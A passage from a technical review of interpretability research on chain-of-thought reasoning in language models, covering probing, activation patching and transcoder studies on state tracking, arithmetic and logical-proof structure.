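Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, described a small circuit that fetches both the latest state and the next item of input. They trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on simple tasks, such as deciding whether a row of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The input ends with a marker, and the model then writes one state for each item of input. The latest state is easy to get because it is the token the model has just written, but to find the next item, the model has to keep count of how many it has already processed.

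Suppose three moves occupy positions 1 to 3, the marker is at position 4, and the state after the first move is at position 5. At position 5, the first head finds the marker's position, and the model calculates 5 − 4 + 1 = 2. The second head reads the second move from position 2, and a feed-forward part applies the rule.

The attention patterns in the trained models matched this description and hardly varied with the input's contents. The heads also didn't depend on the rule. After training a model to copy its input, the researchers retrained only the second layer's feed-forward part to track odd and even, and the model solved the new task perfectly. But this way of counting works only if the model writes exactly one state per move, which models rarely do in ordinary reasoning.

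### Neurons for states

A finite state automaton has a fixed list of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current one and an input. The three boxes form an automaton with six states. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer like GPT-2 to write every intermediate state and looked for an automaton inside it. Their problems had 60 states, each with its own token, and the hardest involved rearrangements of five objects.

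Patching showed that the feed-forward parts of late layers largely determined the next state. The researchers then examined the neurons there. In the box example, three combinations of a starting order and an exchange lead to "coin, key, ring": exchanging 1 and 2 in "key, coin, ring", exchanging 1 and 3 in "ring, key, coin", and exchanging 2 and 3 in "coin, ring, key". A neuron for "coin, key, ring" should respond to all three combinations and to no others.

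With 60 states, each state has 60 such combinations. Zhang and colleagues could assign 90% of the neurons in the last layer to a particular state, though only about 15.5% responded to exactly the right combinations. They also compared the sets of neurons, N and N′, that were active for two different prompts:

overlap = |N ∩ N′| / |N ∪ N′|

If two prompts each activate 40 neurons and have 38 in common, their overlap is 38 out of 42 distinct neurons, or about 0.9. On average, the overlap was close to 1 when both prompts led to the same state and close to 0 when they led to different ones. Different histories that end in the same state therefore tend to activate nearly the same neurons, as expected if the model works like an automaton.

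But in this task, the next state is also the next word. Neurons in the last layer that only promote a certain word would show much the same pattern, so the overlap doesn't prove that the model represents the state separately from the token that names it. A test in which several words could describe the same state would distinguish between these two explanations.

The researchers also put errors into the written states. An error in any state but the latest made almost no difference, as expected if each step uses only the latest one. When the latest state was wrong, the model named the correct next state only 1.7% of the time. This is good evidence that the model relies on the written state, but the accuracy figure doesn't show whether it applied the move correctly to the wrong state or was confused by the error. Exchanging the same boxes in two different arrangements always gives two different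 results, so a model that correctly applied the move to the wrong state would always miss the correct answer. A model that picked one of the 60 states at random would be right 1.7% of the time.

After the researchers added errors of this kind to the training data, accuracy rose to 89.6%. They propose that the model learned to ignore the written word and use the hidden states of the previous step, where it had already computed the correct state. But the model could also have recalculated the state from earlier written ones, which were still correct.

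Training with skipped steps taught the model to look ahead. Probes could then read the next three states, the more distant ones only in later layers. Accuracy still fell on sequences longer than the 20-move maximum used in training, from 99% with 20 moves to 87% with 22 and zero with 30. The rule for applying a move is the same at any length, so the model may have had trouble finding the right move to apply.

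### Retained notes and fresh reasoning

Those models wrote down every state because their training required it. A pretrained model that works through a task over several turns might depend on conclusions it wrote earlier, or it might recompute the current state each time. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, distinguished between these possibilities in a small file system.

Three log files and a report are each either locked or unlocked. The model issues one command per turn and has to archive the unlocked logs without touching a locked file. The first message gives the lock state of every file. Later, a background job occasionally switches a lock and reports which file it changed, but not whether the file is now locked. As with "Exchange 2 and 3", the model needs the earlier state to work out the new one, although a lock is a property of one file rather than a relation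 between two.

The researchers varied whether the model reasoned before each command and whether its earlier reasoning stayed in the prompt. The prompt kept all messages and commands in every condition, so the model could always reconstruct the locks from them.

When Qwen3 8B didn't reason, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule about locks. When it reasoned on every turn but lost all its earlier reasoning, the rate fell to about 2%. Keeping the earlier reasoning lowered the rate by only another 0.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Qwen3.5 9B's rate was 15.2% without reasoning and 3.4–4.8% with it. Keeping earlier reasoning mattered more when episodes lasted sixteen turns instead of eight. In the longer episodes, keeping all of it reduced Qwen3 8B's rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

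Old reasoning also helped models that had to act without new reasoning. It cut violations to about one per 100 decisions in both models, from about five in Qwen3 and about ten in Qwen3.5, though partly because the models tried to move fewer files.

A model's notes can go out of date. In one experiment, the model had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and a background job then switched the lock, so the file was now locked. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3 moved the locked file in 31 of 75 cases, compared with 10 when the researchers had removed its notes. With the notes in the prompt, fresh reasoning increased how much the announcement of the switch shifted the model's choices in the right direction. On a scale from −1 to 1, this shift rose from 0.07 to 0.33 in Qwen3 and from 0.11 to 0.31 in Qwen3.5.

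Qwen3 moved the locked file in 21 cases even when it reasoned. In all of them, the same lock had switched at least once before. When the researchers reran the test, labelling each announcement with its place in the sequence cut these errors from 26 to 13. The model apparently had trouble telling apart two announcements about the same file.

Qwen3 also tended to give outdated values when the researchers asked it directly, without reasoning, whether a file was locked. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, its answers scored 0.99 if the lock hadn't changed since the prompt last described it. After an odd number of switches, which left the lock in the opposite state, they scored 0.28, well below chance. That score rose to 0.77 when the model wrote out its own reasoning first.

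Mouseli and Moayedi varied the text just before the command in 400 saved prompts per model to find out what makes reasoning useful. The table shows how many attempts broke the rule.

| Text before the command | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 40% |
| Dots, as many as the reasoning had tokens | 47% | 40% |
| Reasoning from another episode | 82% | 40% |
| Correct table of locks and locations | 32% | 16% |
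| The model's own reasoning | 6% | 4% |

Some of these rates come from fewer than 30 attempts, but the advantage of the model's own reasoning is too large to be due to chance. The results with dots rule out length alone as the cause. A correct table of the locks helped much less than reasoning did, even though the models could read it almost perfectly when asked about a lock. They often moved files that the table listed as locked, so evidently they could know the state without working out what it meant for the next command.

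In another test, the researchers swapped the reasoning between two versions of a history that differed only in whether one file was locked. When the reasoning treated the locked file as unlocked, Qwen3 moved it in 43 of 114 cases, about as often as when the file really was unlocked. Changing the history while keeping the reasoning fixed altered the choice in at most two cases. But editing only the reasoning's statements about the lock changed just one choice. The action seems to follow the plan at the end of the reasoning more than the facts stated earlier.

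Even in Qwen3.5, where swapped reasoning had little effect once the lock had switched, fresh reasoning clearly reduced mistakes. But the title's contrast between computation and memory applies only across turns. Within one turn, the model may write a conclusion and rely on it many tokens later, which also uses memory.

### Replacing one written result

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, replaced written results one at a time to find which ones a model uses, because swapping all the reasoning can't show this. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B to multiply long numbers digit by digit and to find the path through a grid of numbers with the largest total. They then changed one number in the model's written steps, deleted everything after it and let the model continue.

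For example, to work out 8493 × 7, the model first multiplies 3 by 7, writes the digit 1 and carries 2. Next, 9 × 7 is 63, and adding the carry gives 65, so the next digit is 5. The final result is 59451. When the researchers changed the carry to 4, the model followed the same procedure with the false value. It got 67, wrote 7 as the next digit, and gave 59471 as the final result.

Changing a written number does not always change the result. In 7967 × 1000, changing a carry from 0 to 9 altered the next digit but not the result of the multiplication. The model seems to have learned that multiplying by 1 means copying the number, so it ignored the digits it had written. Shortcuts like this were the most common reason a replacement did not have the expected effect.

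Replacements succeeded more often in the grid problems, where a success meant that the model's output matched a simulation with the changed number. The task may explain some of that difference. If the changed number isn't on the best path, the final total stays the same, so the output could match even if the change had no effect on the model.

The words around the numbers were mostly unnecessary. After training on steps stripped down to numbers and symbols, the model multiplied about as well as before. It also multiplied well when a single vector replaced each intermediate result, but on the grids, which involve larger numbers, this replacement could lower accuracy by nine percentage points. Because Zhu and colleagues retrained the model for each format, these results show what a model can learn to do without, but not that an ordinary model ignores the words in its own reasoning.

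### When a sub-answer becomes readable

A model might use its written results and still have worked out the answer before it began to write. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, checked for this in nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. In a typical problem, the prompt states "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3" and asks for A. After three examples, the models write:

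A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, B = 5, A = 1 + B, A = 1 + 5, A = 6

The researchers trained a separate probe for each token position and layer to read the values of A and B from the hidden states. In Qwen2.5 7B, no probe on the prompt got A right more than 18% of the time, or B more than 51%. During the written steps, probes reached 100% accuracy on both, typically just a few tokens before the number appeared in the text. The other models followed the same pattern, though in Qwen2.5 32B, probes got B right in up to 67% of cases before the model began to write. When the prompt included a variable that the answer didn't require, no probe got its value right more than 44% of the time. Models thus appear to compute values when they need them, much as they gather the contents of a box when asked about it.

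Kudo and colleagues then kept the text fixed and patched in hidden states from a problem with different numbers. Patching at the written steps could change the final answer, but patching at the prompt had little effect. In Qwen2.5 7B, a patch worked only if it was in the equation containing the target number or in the latest equation stating the information needed for that number. Other model families also depended slightly on the prompt.

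The format of the steps partly explains this result. The models copy each equation from the prompt before solving it, so when they compute B, "B = 2 + 3" is already in the nearby text. Keeping the text of the steps fixed also means the prompt can't affect the answer through the words the model copies from it, which is the main way it could matter. The experiment is good evidence that the models hadn't worked out the answer in advance, but it doesn't show whether the prompt would affect their answers if the steps were less complete.

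### From arithmetic to relations

In these problems, writing "B = 5" saves the model from repeating earlier work, just as "the key is in box 3" does in the box problem. The general finding that models can read intermediate results back from their own text therefore probably applies to relations too, and the experiments on file locks support this.

The details may not apply as well to relational reasoning. The number 5 means the same thing in every problem, whereas "box 3" or "Beth" matters only because of what the prompt links to it. To use a written relation, a model has to bind the new mention to the right entity and keep track of the relation's direction. Arithmetic problems hardly test either ability. Kudo and colleagues also excluded problems in which a variable changes its value, so their experiments didn't test whether models use the new value instead of the old one.

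Replacing a written row in the box problem would test this directly. After the second exchange, the researcher could change "coin, ring, key" to "key, ring, coin" and let the model apply the third exchange. A model that uses the written row should put the key in box 1, while one that recalculates from the original moves should put it in box 2. Any other answer would suggest that the change had disrupted the model's tracking. Replacements like this test one fact at a time, unlike methods that score the influence of a whole step.

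### Text that carries a computation without explaining it

Kudo and colleagues call the written steps "faithful reflections of the model's internal computation". Levy and colleagues compare written reasoning to notes on a whiteboard. They argue that the written reasoning can be essential to an answer without explaining how the model reached that answer.

Their example is a program that generates the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. To get each new number, the program pairs the first number so far with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on, multiplies each pair and adds up the products. After 14, this gives

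1·14 + 1·5 + 2·2 + 5·1 + 14·1 = 42

The program needs the earlier numbers to produce 42 this way, but a reader who sees only "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" wouldn't learn how it does so, because the list leaves out the multiplications and additions. A program could also write every number with 10 added, as 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and subtract 10 whenever it reads one back. It would work just as well, but a reader would take the list at face value and be wrong about which numbers the program was using.

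The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because "faithful" has two meanings here. Kudo and colleagues mainly ask whether the answer depends on the written steps, and in their problems it does. Levy and colleagues ask whether the steps describe the model's computation. For example, "B = 2 + 3, B = 5" states a result that the model computes and uses, but it doesn't show how its layers add 2 and 3.

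The replacement experiments answer some of Levy and colleagues' doubts, at least for simple arithmetic. When Zhu and colleagues raised a written carry by 2, the next digit also rose by 2, so the model was using the written value. But the same model wrote out digits that it then did not use when multiplying by 1, and a reader could not have known this from the steps. The computation missing from the text could also take many forms in the box problem. One model might update the boxes one exchange at a time, while another might first merge the exchanges into a single move. Both could write "the key is in box 2", and the sentence would be equally useful to both in later steps.

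## Reading the structure of an argument from hidden states

In the box problem, each new arrangement follows from the previous one and a single move. Other conclusions need two or more earlier results, which may be far apart in the text. To reach them, a model has to track dependencies between steps as well as relations between entities. "Alice has daughter Beth" relates two people. The conclusion that Alice is Carol's grandmother depends on that sentence, and this dependency is a relation between two statements. Dependencies can be the same in a puzzle about heights and a puzzle about a family, and can differ between two correct arguments about the same family.

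### The family puzzle as a graph

Researchers represent the dependencies between statements in an argument as a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. Each node is a statement, and an arrow runs from a statement to every conclusion that uses it directly. "Acyclic" means no statement supports itself, directly or indirectly.

```
(1) Alice has daughter Beth → (3) Beth's mother is Alice ─┐

├→ (5) Carol's grandmother is Alice
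(2) Beth has daughter Carol → (4) Carol's mother is Beth ─┘
```

Zhong, He and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Think with DAGs*, tested whether three properties of such graphs are readable from a model's hidden states. Depth says how far along the argument a statement comes. If L(v) is the number of arrows on the longest route from statement v to the final conclusion, then

depth(v) = (largest L in the graph) − L(v)

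In the family graph, L is 2 for the two premises, 1 for statements 3 and 4, and 0 for the conclusion, so their depths are 0, 1 and 2 respectively. The distance between two statements is the number of arrows on the longest route from one to the other. It is 2 between statements 1 and 5 and undefined between 3 and 4, because neither leads to the other. Two statements are adjacent if an arrow joins them directly.

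Depth differs from order in the text. "Carol's mother is Beth" and "Beth's mother is Alice" both have depth 1. The first comes earlier in the written solution, but they could have appeared in either order.

The longest route matters when an argument uses a result twice. In one of the study's examples, Fiona is cold. Cold people are green, green people are young, people who are green and young are smart, smart people are red, and people who are green and red are nice. "Fiona is green" is a direct premise for "Fiona is nice", but it also leads there through young, smart and red, so the shortest route between the two statements is one step and the longest is four.

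### Recovering depth, distance and adjacency

The Fiona example comes from ProofWriter, a set of logic puzzles that supplies a proof with each answer. Zhong and colleagues turned each proof into a graph. They then gave Qwen3 14B the puzzle's facts and rules followed by one statement from the proof, and averaged the hidden states over that statement's tokens. Call this average z(v). The probes were as simple as possible, with a single list of weights w for each property:

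depth score = w · z(v)

distance score = w · |z(u) − z(v)|

The adjacency probe has the same form as the distance probe, with an extra function that turns the score into a probability. To train the depth probe, the researchers took pairs in which u is one level deeper than v and minimised the penalty ln(1 + e^(−D)), where D is u's score minus v's. The penalty is about 0.13 when D is 2, and about 2.13 when the probe has the order backwards and D is −2.

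All three properties were easiest to recover around layer 25 of 40. The best layer was earlier for shallow statements than for deep ones, and direct links between statements at similar depths became readable before links that skipped several levels. The researchers also combined the three probes to rebuild whole graphs. In the example they illustrate, the probes recovered five of the six arrows at the best layer. The pattern across layers was similar for school mathematics problems, whose graphs GPT-5 mini extracted from worked solutions.

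The probes did worse in all three controls. They recovered much less when the model read a statement without the facts and rules, and even less when word counts or similar features replaced the hidden states. They recovered almost nothing when the correct depths, distances and links were shuffled during training. So the result depends on the model reading the statement together with the facts and rules, and the probes couldn't simply memorise the labels.

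None of these controls tests for text order, but the model read each statement separately after the rules, with no written solution, so the order of the solution's steps couldn't reveal the depths.

Other shortcuts remain. "Fiona is cold" appears word for word among the given facts, but "Fiona is green" doesn't. An attention head that detects repeated text would therefore help separate premises from conclusions, and all three controls would miss this.

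The graphs are also close to simple chains. In the test set, 90% of pairs one level apart had a direct link, compared with 8–11% of pairs further apart. A rule that links two statements exactly when their depths differ by one would be right for 5,425 of its 6,026 predicted links and find 5,425 of the 6,598 real ones. Its F1 score, which combines these two rates and has a maximum of 1, would be 0.86. An adjacency probe could therefore do well by using depth alone. Zhong and colleagues conclude that reasoning isn't purely sequential, but the probe would support this only if it beat the depth rule, particularly on pairs one level apart that belong to different branches.

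### The graph during written reasoning

The researchers next let the models write solutions of up to 8,192 tokens and measured how well the graph could be rebuilt at various points. In one version, they stopped the text and appended each statement from the proof, as before. In the other, they read the hidden states at the model's own latest mention of each statement.

In Qwen3 14B, the graphs were about equally recoverable at the start of correct and incorrect solutions. Recovery then improved steadily in the correct solutions but stayed fairly flat in the incorrect ones. In a 4-billion-parameter version trained to write long chains of thought, recovery rose well before the model began to reach correct answers. In the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, recovery barely improved as the model wrote.

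This is the closest the study comes to showing relational structure build up during a chain of thought, but the test no longer rules out text order as an explanation. A good solution states "Fiona is green" before "Fiona is young", so a probe that could tell early mentions from late ones would recover much of the graph. A wrong solution may omit some statements or put them in an odd order, so the rise could reflect what the model has written as much as how it organises the argument internally. Giving the same probes only the position of each mention would show how much of the rise text order can explain.

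### Nudging hidden states towards the correct graph

Only one experiment in the study tests whether the structure affects the answer. Zhong and colleagues paused Qwen3 4B after 384 tokens and located the statements it had mentioned so far. They calculated a small change to the layer 21 hidden states at those statements that would bring the three probes' readings closer to the correct graph. They then moved the states in that direction by at most 0.1% of their length, recomputed everything that depends on them, and let the model continue. In some runs they repeated this after 1,024 and 2,048 tokens.

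The table shows how many of 363 attempts gave the right answer. Each row covers 121 puzzles with three attempts each.

| Original answer | No nudge | One nudge | Two nudges | Three nudges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 47 (13%) | 63 (17%) | 71 (20%) | 73 (20%) |
| Right | 332 (91%) | 331 (91%) | 336 (93%) | 334 (92%) |

Three nudges repaired about seven more attempts in every hundred. The paper reports this as a 55% increase, which is correct but sounds larger because the baseline success rate was low. The gain from one nudge could be chance, since the attempts come from only 121 puzzles, but the gain from three is less likely to be.

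General disruption is unlikely to explain the corrected answers. Since every answer was either true or false, a nudge that merely disrupted the model would have corrected some wrong answers, but it would also have made some right answers wrong, and the right answers barely changed.

It is less clear that the graph itself caused the effect. The researchers compared the nudges only with no nudge, not with nudges of the same size in random directions or towards a different puzzle's graph. Such controls matter because, in the experiments on renamed actions, vectors for the wrong action sometimes helped as much as vectors for the right one. The correct graph also comes from the solution, so nudging towards it may give the model a hint about the answer. The experiment suggests that the decoded directions affect behaviour, but it doesn't establish that the model uses them to represent dependencies.

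### Comparing the state before and after reasoning

Another, simpler question is whether the hidden states contain the answer yet. *Reasoning as State Transition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines this in seven versions of Qwen2.5 7B, from the original pretrained model to several trained for reasoning. Two of the tasks are relational. In zebra puzzles, the model must work out who lives in which house from clues such as "Bob is directly left of Carol". The other task chains statements like "All W are Rho" and "All Rho are S" over 3 to 25 steps. The paper also includes mathematics problems and, for comparison, factual questions that need little reasoning.

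They probed the last token's hidden state in the final layer. To tell the model which house or category the probe was about, they added special tokens to the end of the text and trained the vectors for those tokens along with the classifier. This makes the probe more powerful than a plain linear one, so they also tested it on a network with random parameters. That network scored 51–54% on true-or-false questions, close to guessing, but 35–57% on multiple-choice syllogisms, well above the 25% expected by chance. Surface cues may therefore account for part of the pretrained model's near-perfect scores on syllogisms.

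Before the models wrote any reasoning, the probe correctly classified 60% of statements about the hardest zebra puzzles and 81% of those about the easiest. Further training raised the probe's accuracy across the zebra tasks by at most 5.3 percentage points, but raised the accuracy of the models' written answers by up to 33 points. Training for reasoning evidently does little to help a model reach the answer without written reasoning.

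To track the hidden state during reasoning, the researchers appended increasing amounts of the model's own chain of thought, up to 5,120 tokens, and trained probes on the resulting texts. For the strongest reasoning models, the answer became steadily easier to decode on zebra puzzles and mathematics and stayed about as easy to decode on factual questions. On syllogisms, the probe was nearly perfect before the model wrote anything, and its accuracy generally fell as the text grew, most of all in the strong reasoning models.

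Zhang and colleagues then compared the probability the probe assigned to the right answer before and after reasoning. In the two models they analysed this way, the correlation was at most 0.36. The early reading was also a poor guide to whether the written answer would be correct. On true-or-false tasks, a randomly chosen correct response had a higher reading than a randomly chosen incorrect one only 51–59% of the time before reasoning, compared with 62–90% after. They conclude that the model constructs its answer while writing instead of putting an initial thought into words.

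That may be true, but the weak correlations don't prove it. On hard zebra puzzles, the early reading is only slightly more accurate than guessing, so it is a noisy measurement and would correlate weakly with anything. On syllogisms, almost every early reading is right, which leaves little variation to correlate. The two readings also come from different tokens, so they don't show that the model revises its representation of the prompt.

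### Relevant text against extra computation

A longer text gives the model more content and more computation. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's chain of thought before probing the model. The replacements were a row of dots as long as the original, up to five repetitions of the problem, a chain of thought about an unrelated decryption puzzle, and chains of thought other models wrote for the same problem.

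None of the first three improved the probe's accuracy. When a model read relevant reasoning from another model, accuracy depended more on which model had written the text than on which model was reading it. Even the original pretrained model formed better representations when it read reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. This agrees with the block-stacking experiments, in which a base model's vectors for renamed actions converged when it read a reasoning model's text.

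The comparison is convincing evidence that content matters more than length for these models, which had no special training in using dots. A model trained to compute over meaningless tokens might give a different result.

But this "content" can include the answer itself. A finished solution to a zebra puzzle usually contains a sentence such as "Alice lives in house 1", which the probe could pick up without the model having combined any clues. If that explained the improvement, the other models' texts would help in proportion to how often they state the right answer, much as Zhang and colleagues found. Deleting every sentence that names the answer would test this. If the probe still improved, the earlier steps would be contributing something besides the stated answer.

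These tests also change the text and measure the hidden states, so they don't show what the model would write next. The file-lock experiments did measure the model's next command, and they gave a similar result. This makes it more likely that the effect of content extends to behaviour.

### Recognising the kind of step

In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied what kind of operation a model is performing at a given moment, which neither of the other studies examined. They divided models' solutions to mathematics problems into steps and had GPT-5 give each step one of eight labels, such as recalling a formula, breaking a problem into parts, deducing a conclusion or doing arithmetic. GPT-5 agreed with the majority of human annotators on 64 of 84 steps, so the labels are only approximately right.

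For each operation, the researchers took the average hidden state for steps that perform it and subtracted the average for all other steps. They then scored new steps by how far their hidden states pointed in the resulting direction. In the table, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of one operation from the rest.

| Model | Position in the solution | Words in the step | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
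| Qwen3 8B | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Hidden states do better than either alternative, though word counts alone come close in Qwen2.5. Hidden states have an advantage in this comparison because they can contain information from everything earlier in the solution, while the word counts cover only the step itself. A text classifier that also read the preceding steps might close the gap. Stronger evidence comes from common words like "so" and "the", where the hidden states began to differ by operation in the middle layers even though the words were identical.

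Jeong and colleagues also stopped the first token of a step from attending to the 30 tokens before it. This generally weakened the match between that token's state and the step's operation, so the state depends on the preceding reasoning. For comparison, they trained probes to recognise questions, responses and other functions of speech in a Harry Potter novel. The same masking had no overall effect there, but those probes were much less accurate to begin with, so they were less likely to detect an effect.

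The masking changes a representation, but the researchers didn't test whether it changes the solution, and they didn't steer the model with the directions they found. Their results therefore show that the operations can be decoded from the hidden states, but not that they play a role in the answer.

They would also reveal little about relations if they did have one. In the family puzzle, "Carol's mother is Beth" and "So the grandmother is Alice" could both count as deductions. The label doesn't show that the second depends on two earlier statements, or which ones. It also doesn't show whether a deduction is valid. When Qwen3 8B made a factual mistake, the operation in that step was still almost as easy to identify, with a score of 0.955 compared with 0.971 for sound steps in the same failed solutions.

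### Arguments of the same form about different subjects

If a model represents the form of an argument, two arguments with the same form should produce similar patterns in its hidden states, even when one is about weather and the other about sport. In *The Geometry of Reasoning*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this with 30 logical forms of 8 to 16 steps each. GPT-5 wrote versions of them on 20 topics and in English, Chinese, German and Japanese, 2,430 arguments in total. The researchers then ran the arguments through six small Qwen and Llama models.

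The researchers averaged the final layer's hidden states over each step of an argument, so that each step became a point, y(t), and the argument became a path through these points. They compared paths by the position of their points, their velocity and their curvature. Velocity is the change from one step to the next, y(t) − y(t − 1). Curvature is how sharply the path bends. It equals 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle through three successive points.

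Suppose a path in two dimensions goes through (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The circle through these points has a radius of about 0.71, so the curvature is about 1.41. A second path through (5, 5), (6, 5) and (6, 6) has a different position but the same velocities and curvature. A third, through (5, 5), (5, 6) and (4, 6), has different velocities but the same curvature. If a path's position depends on the topic and its movement depends on the logic, arguments with the same logic but different topics should differ in position and agree in velocity and curvature.

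The table gives the average similarity between arguments in Qwen3 0.6B that share a logical form, a topic or a language.

| Measure | Same form | Same topic | Same language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Velocity | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Curvature | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Curvature, steps shuffled | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The other models gave similar results. Language has the largest effect on position, while logical form has the largest effect on velocity and especially on curvature. But a velocity similarity of 0.17 is low, so most of each step-to-step change depends on something other than logical form.

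Zhou and colleagues take the results as evidence that logic governs how the model's hidden states move, but sentence form is a simpler explanation. Arguments built on the same template probably have an "if" sentence, a plain fact and a "therefore" in the same places, whatever their topic. If each kind of sentence shifts the hidden states in a typical way, the paths for these arguments will bend in the same places even if the model doesn't represent which statements follow from which.

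Shuffling the steps doesn't rule out that the similarity in curvature comes from the sentences' form rather than their logical order. If each argument received its own random order, the "if" sentences no longer lined up between arguments, so the similarity would have disappeared under either explanation. Shuffling every argument of one form in the same way would distinguish the two explanations, because the sentence types would still line up but the conclusions would no longer follow from the steps before them. If the curvature stayed similar, the similarity would reflect the sentences' form, and if the similarity fell to near zero, it would depend on their logical order.

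Either result would apply only to how models process text they are given, because GPT-5 wrote every argument in advance and Zhou and colleagues explicitly exclude generation. They also did not change anything inside the models, so the paths only describe hidden states. There is no evidence yet that a model reasons differently when its path bends the wrong way.

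## Following a relation from one written step to the next

Most methods for reading an argument's structure leave the model unchanged. To learn whether a relation in one written step affects a later step, researchers have to change the relation and see whether the later step changes. They can do this at many points in a written solution.

### Why patching one token is not enough

A model might write the solution "Carol's mother is Beth. Beth's mother is Alice. So the grandmother is Alice." When it is about to write the last name, both the prompt and the solution already contain the link between Beth and Alice, so patching either copy alone may have no effect. In that case, only patching both copies together would show that the model depends on the link.

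The link also takes a different form when the model restates it. The prompt gives the daughter's name second, so the states at "Beth" can record who her mother is, while the solution gives the mother's name second, so the states at "Alice" can record whose mother she is. The full stop after "Alice" may hold a copy of the whole relation. Patching the states at one of these tokens tests only one of these forms.

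Researchers must also decide what to do with the tokens that follow the patched one. If they recompute those tokens, the edit affects them too, so they can't attribute the effect to the patched token alone. If they keep the old states, those states may still hold the original relation and pass it on.

Trying every combination of head outputs isn't practical. A small model with 24 layers of 14 heads each has 336 heads, so a 25-token solution produces 8,400 head outputs and more than 35 million pairs of them.

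### Scanning a whole solution

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) scanned every token that Qwen2.5 0.5B wrote while solving 32 arithmetic word problems. One prompt contained a worked example with steps, so the model wrote its own steps before "The answer is". The other contained an example with only an answer and ended with "The answer is", so the model had to answer immediately. They took the output of one attention head at one written token in the first run and inserted it into the same head in the second run, at the point where the model chooses its answer. They repeated this for every head and token, which took about 30 seconds per token.

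They scored the patches in two ways. The margin recovery ratio has the same form as the patching effect defined earlier, but D is now the raw score of the right answer minus that of its strongest rival. The other score, Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares P, the probabilities of all possible next tokens in the patched run, with Q, the probabilities in the run with steps:

JSD = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

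It is 0 when the two runs give identical probabilities and ln 2, about 0.69, when no token is possible in both.

Patching any single head did little to move the direct run towards the run with steps, so the researchers patched groups of heads. They sorted the written tokens by part of speech, such as nouns, numbers and verbs, and averaged each head's effect within each class. They then patched the three best heads from every class together, which came to between 7 and 22 heads per problem.

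| Source of the patched outputs | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| No patch | 0.387 |
| Steps for the same problem | 0.242 |
| Steps for a different problem | 0.259 |
| Random numbers | 0.402 |

Steps for a different problem closed almost 90% as much of the gap as the problem's own steps. Dura and colleagues infer that the heads' support for reasoning is partly reusable across problems. This result also means that most of the shift doesn't depend on facts about the problem being solved. If steps about Diana's family moved the model nearly as far as steps about Alice's, we wouldn't conclude that the patched outputs contain "Alice is Beth's mother". Some of the shift may come from other differences between the prompts, since the worked examples gave answers like "4" and the direct ones answers like "7.0".

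By the other score, patching with the problem's own steps recovered only 18% of the margin on average, compared with about zero for random numbers. This figure is probably too high, because the researchers chose the heads for each problem using the same score they then reported. The random control went through a similar selection but with fewer candidates, so it had fewer chances to score well by luck.

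The method chose head 10 in layer 14 most often, in 21 to 26 of the 32 problems, depending on the score and the source of the steps. Between 70% and 76% of the chosen heads were in the middle third of the model. But so were 60–64% of the heads chosen with random numbers, and layer 14 was again the most common layer. Part of the pattern therefore reflects where the model is sensitive to any disturbance.

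### Removing the chosen heads

To test whether the model needs these heads, the researchers set the heads' outputs to zero. The table shows how many of the 32 problems the model got right when they zeroed the heads chosen by divergence.

| Heads removed | Equation only | Direct answer | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Chosen with the problem's own steps | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Chosen with another problem's steps | 2 | 2 | 3 |
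| Chosen with random numbers | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Picked at random | 11 | 5 | 12 |

The model clearly relies on the chosen heads when it writes steps. But removing the heads chosen with random numbers left only four correct solutions, and the difference between zero and four could be due to chance. The chosen heads also matter for equations with no story and no steps, so they aren't specific to written reasoning, as Dura and colleagues acknowledge.

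One of the resulting mistakes looks like a failure of binding. The worked example was about John sharing 24 cookies among 6 friends, and the problem asked how many planks he could secure with his nails. Without the chosen heads, the model wrote that John had 24 planks to share among 6 friends, linking numbers from the example to an object from the problem. In a different problem, it repeated "2 feet * 12 feet = 24 feet" and never reached an answer. It also answered 28 to "28.0 - 15.0 =", which involves no story, so the damage isn't limited to binding.

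The scan covers the whole solution but patches only into the answer position, so it can't show how a relation passes from one written step to the next. To test this, a researcher could take two solutions with the same wording except for the name of Beth's mother, Alice in the first and Diana in the second. They could then copy the head outputs at the sentence naming the mother from the second solution into the first, and check every later token to see where "Diana" becomes more likely.

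### Attribution graphs for single steps

The feed-forward parts of a model are hard to include in an attribution graph because a single neuron often takes part in many unrelated computations. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) replaced these parts in Llama 3.1 8B with transcoders. A transcoder is a network that learns to reproduce a feed-forward part's output from the same input. Only a few of its units, called features, are active at a time, and they are easier to interpret than neurons. Each transcoder had 131,072 features, and at most 128 could be active at any token.

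Suppose that feature i adds the vector d(i) to the hidden state and that feature j, in a later layer, responds to the vector e(j). Leaving aside the rescaling between layers, the direct influence of i on j at the same token is

influence(i → j) = a(i) × (d(i) · e(j))

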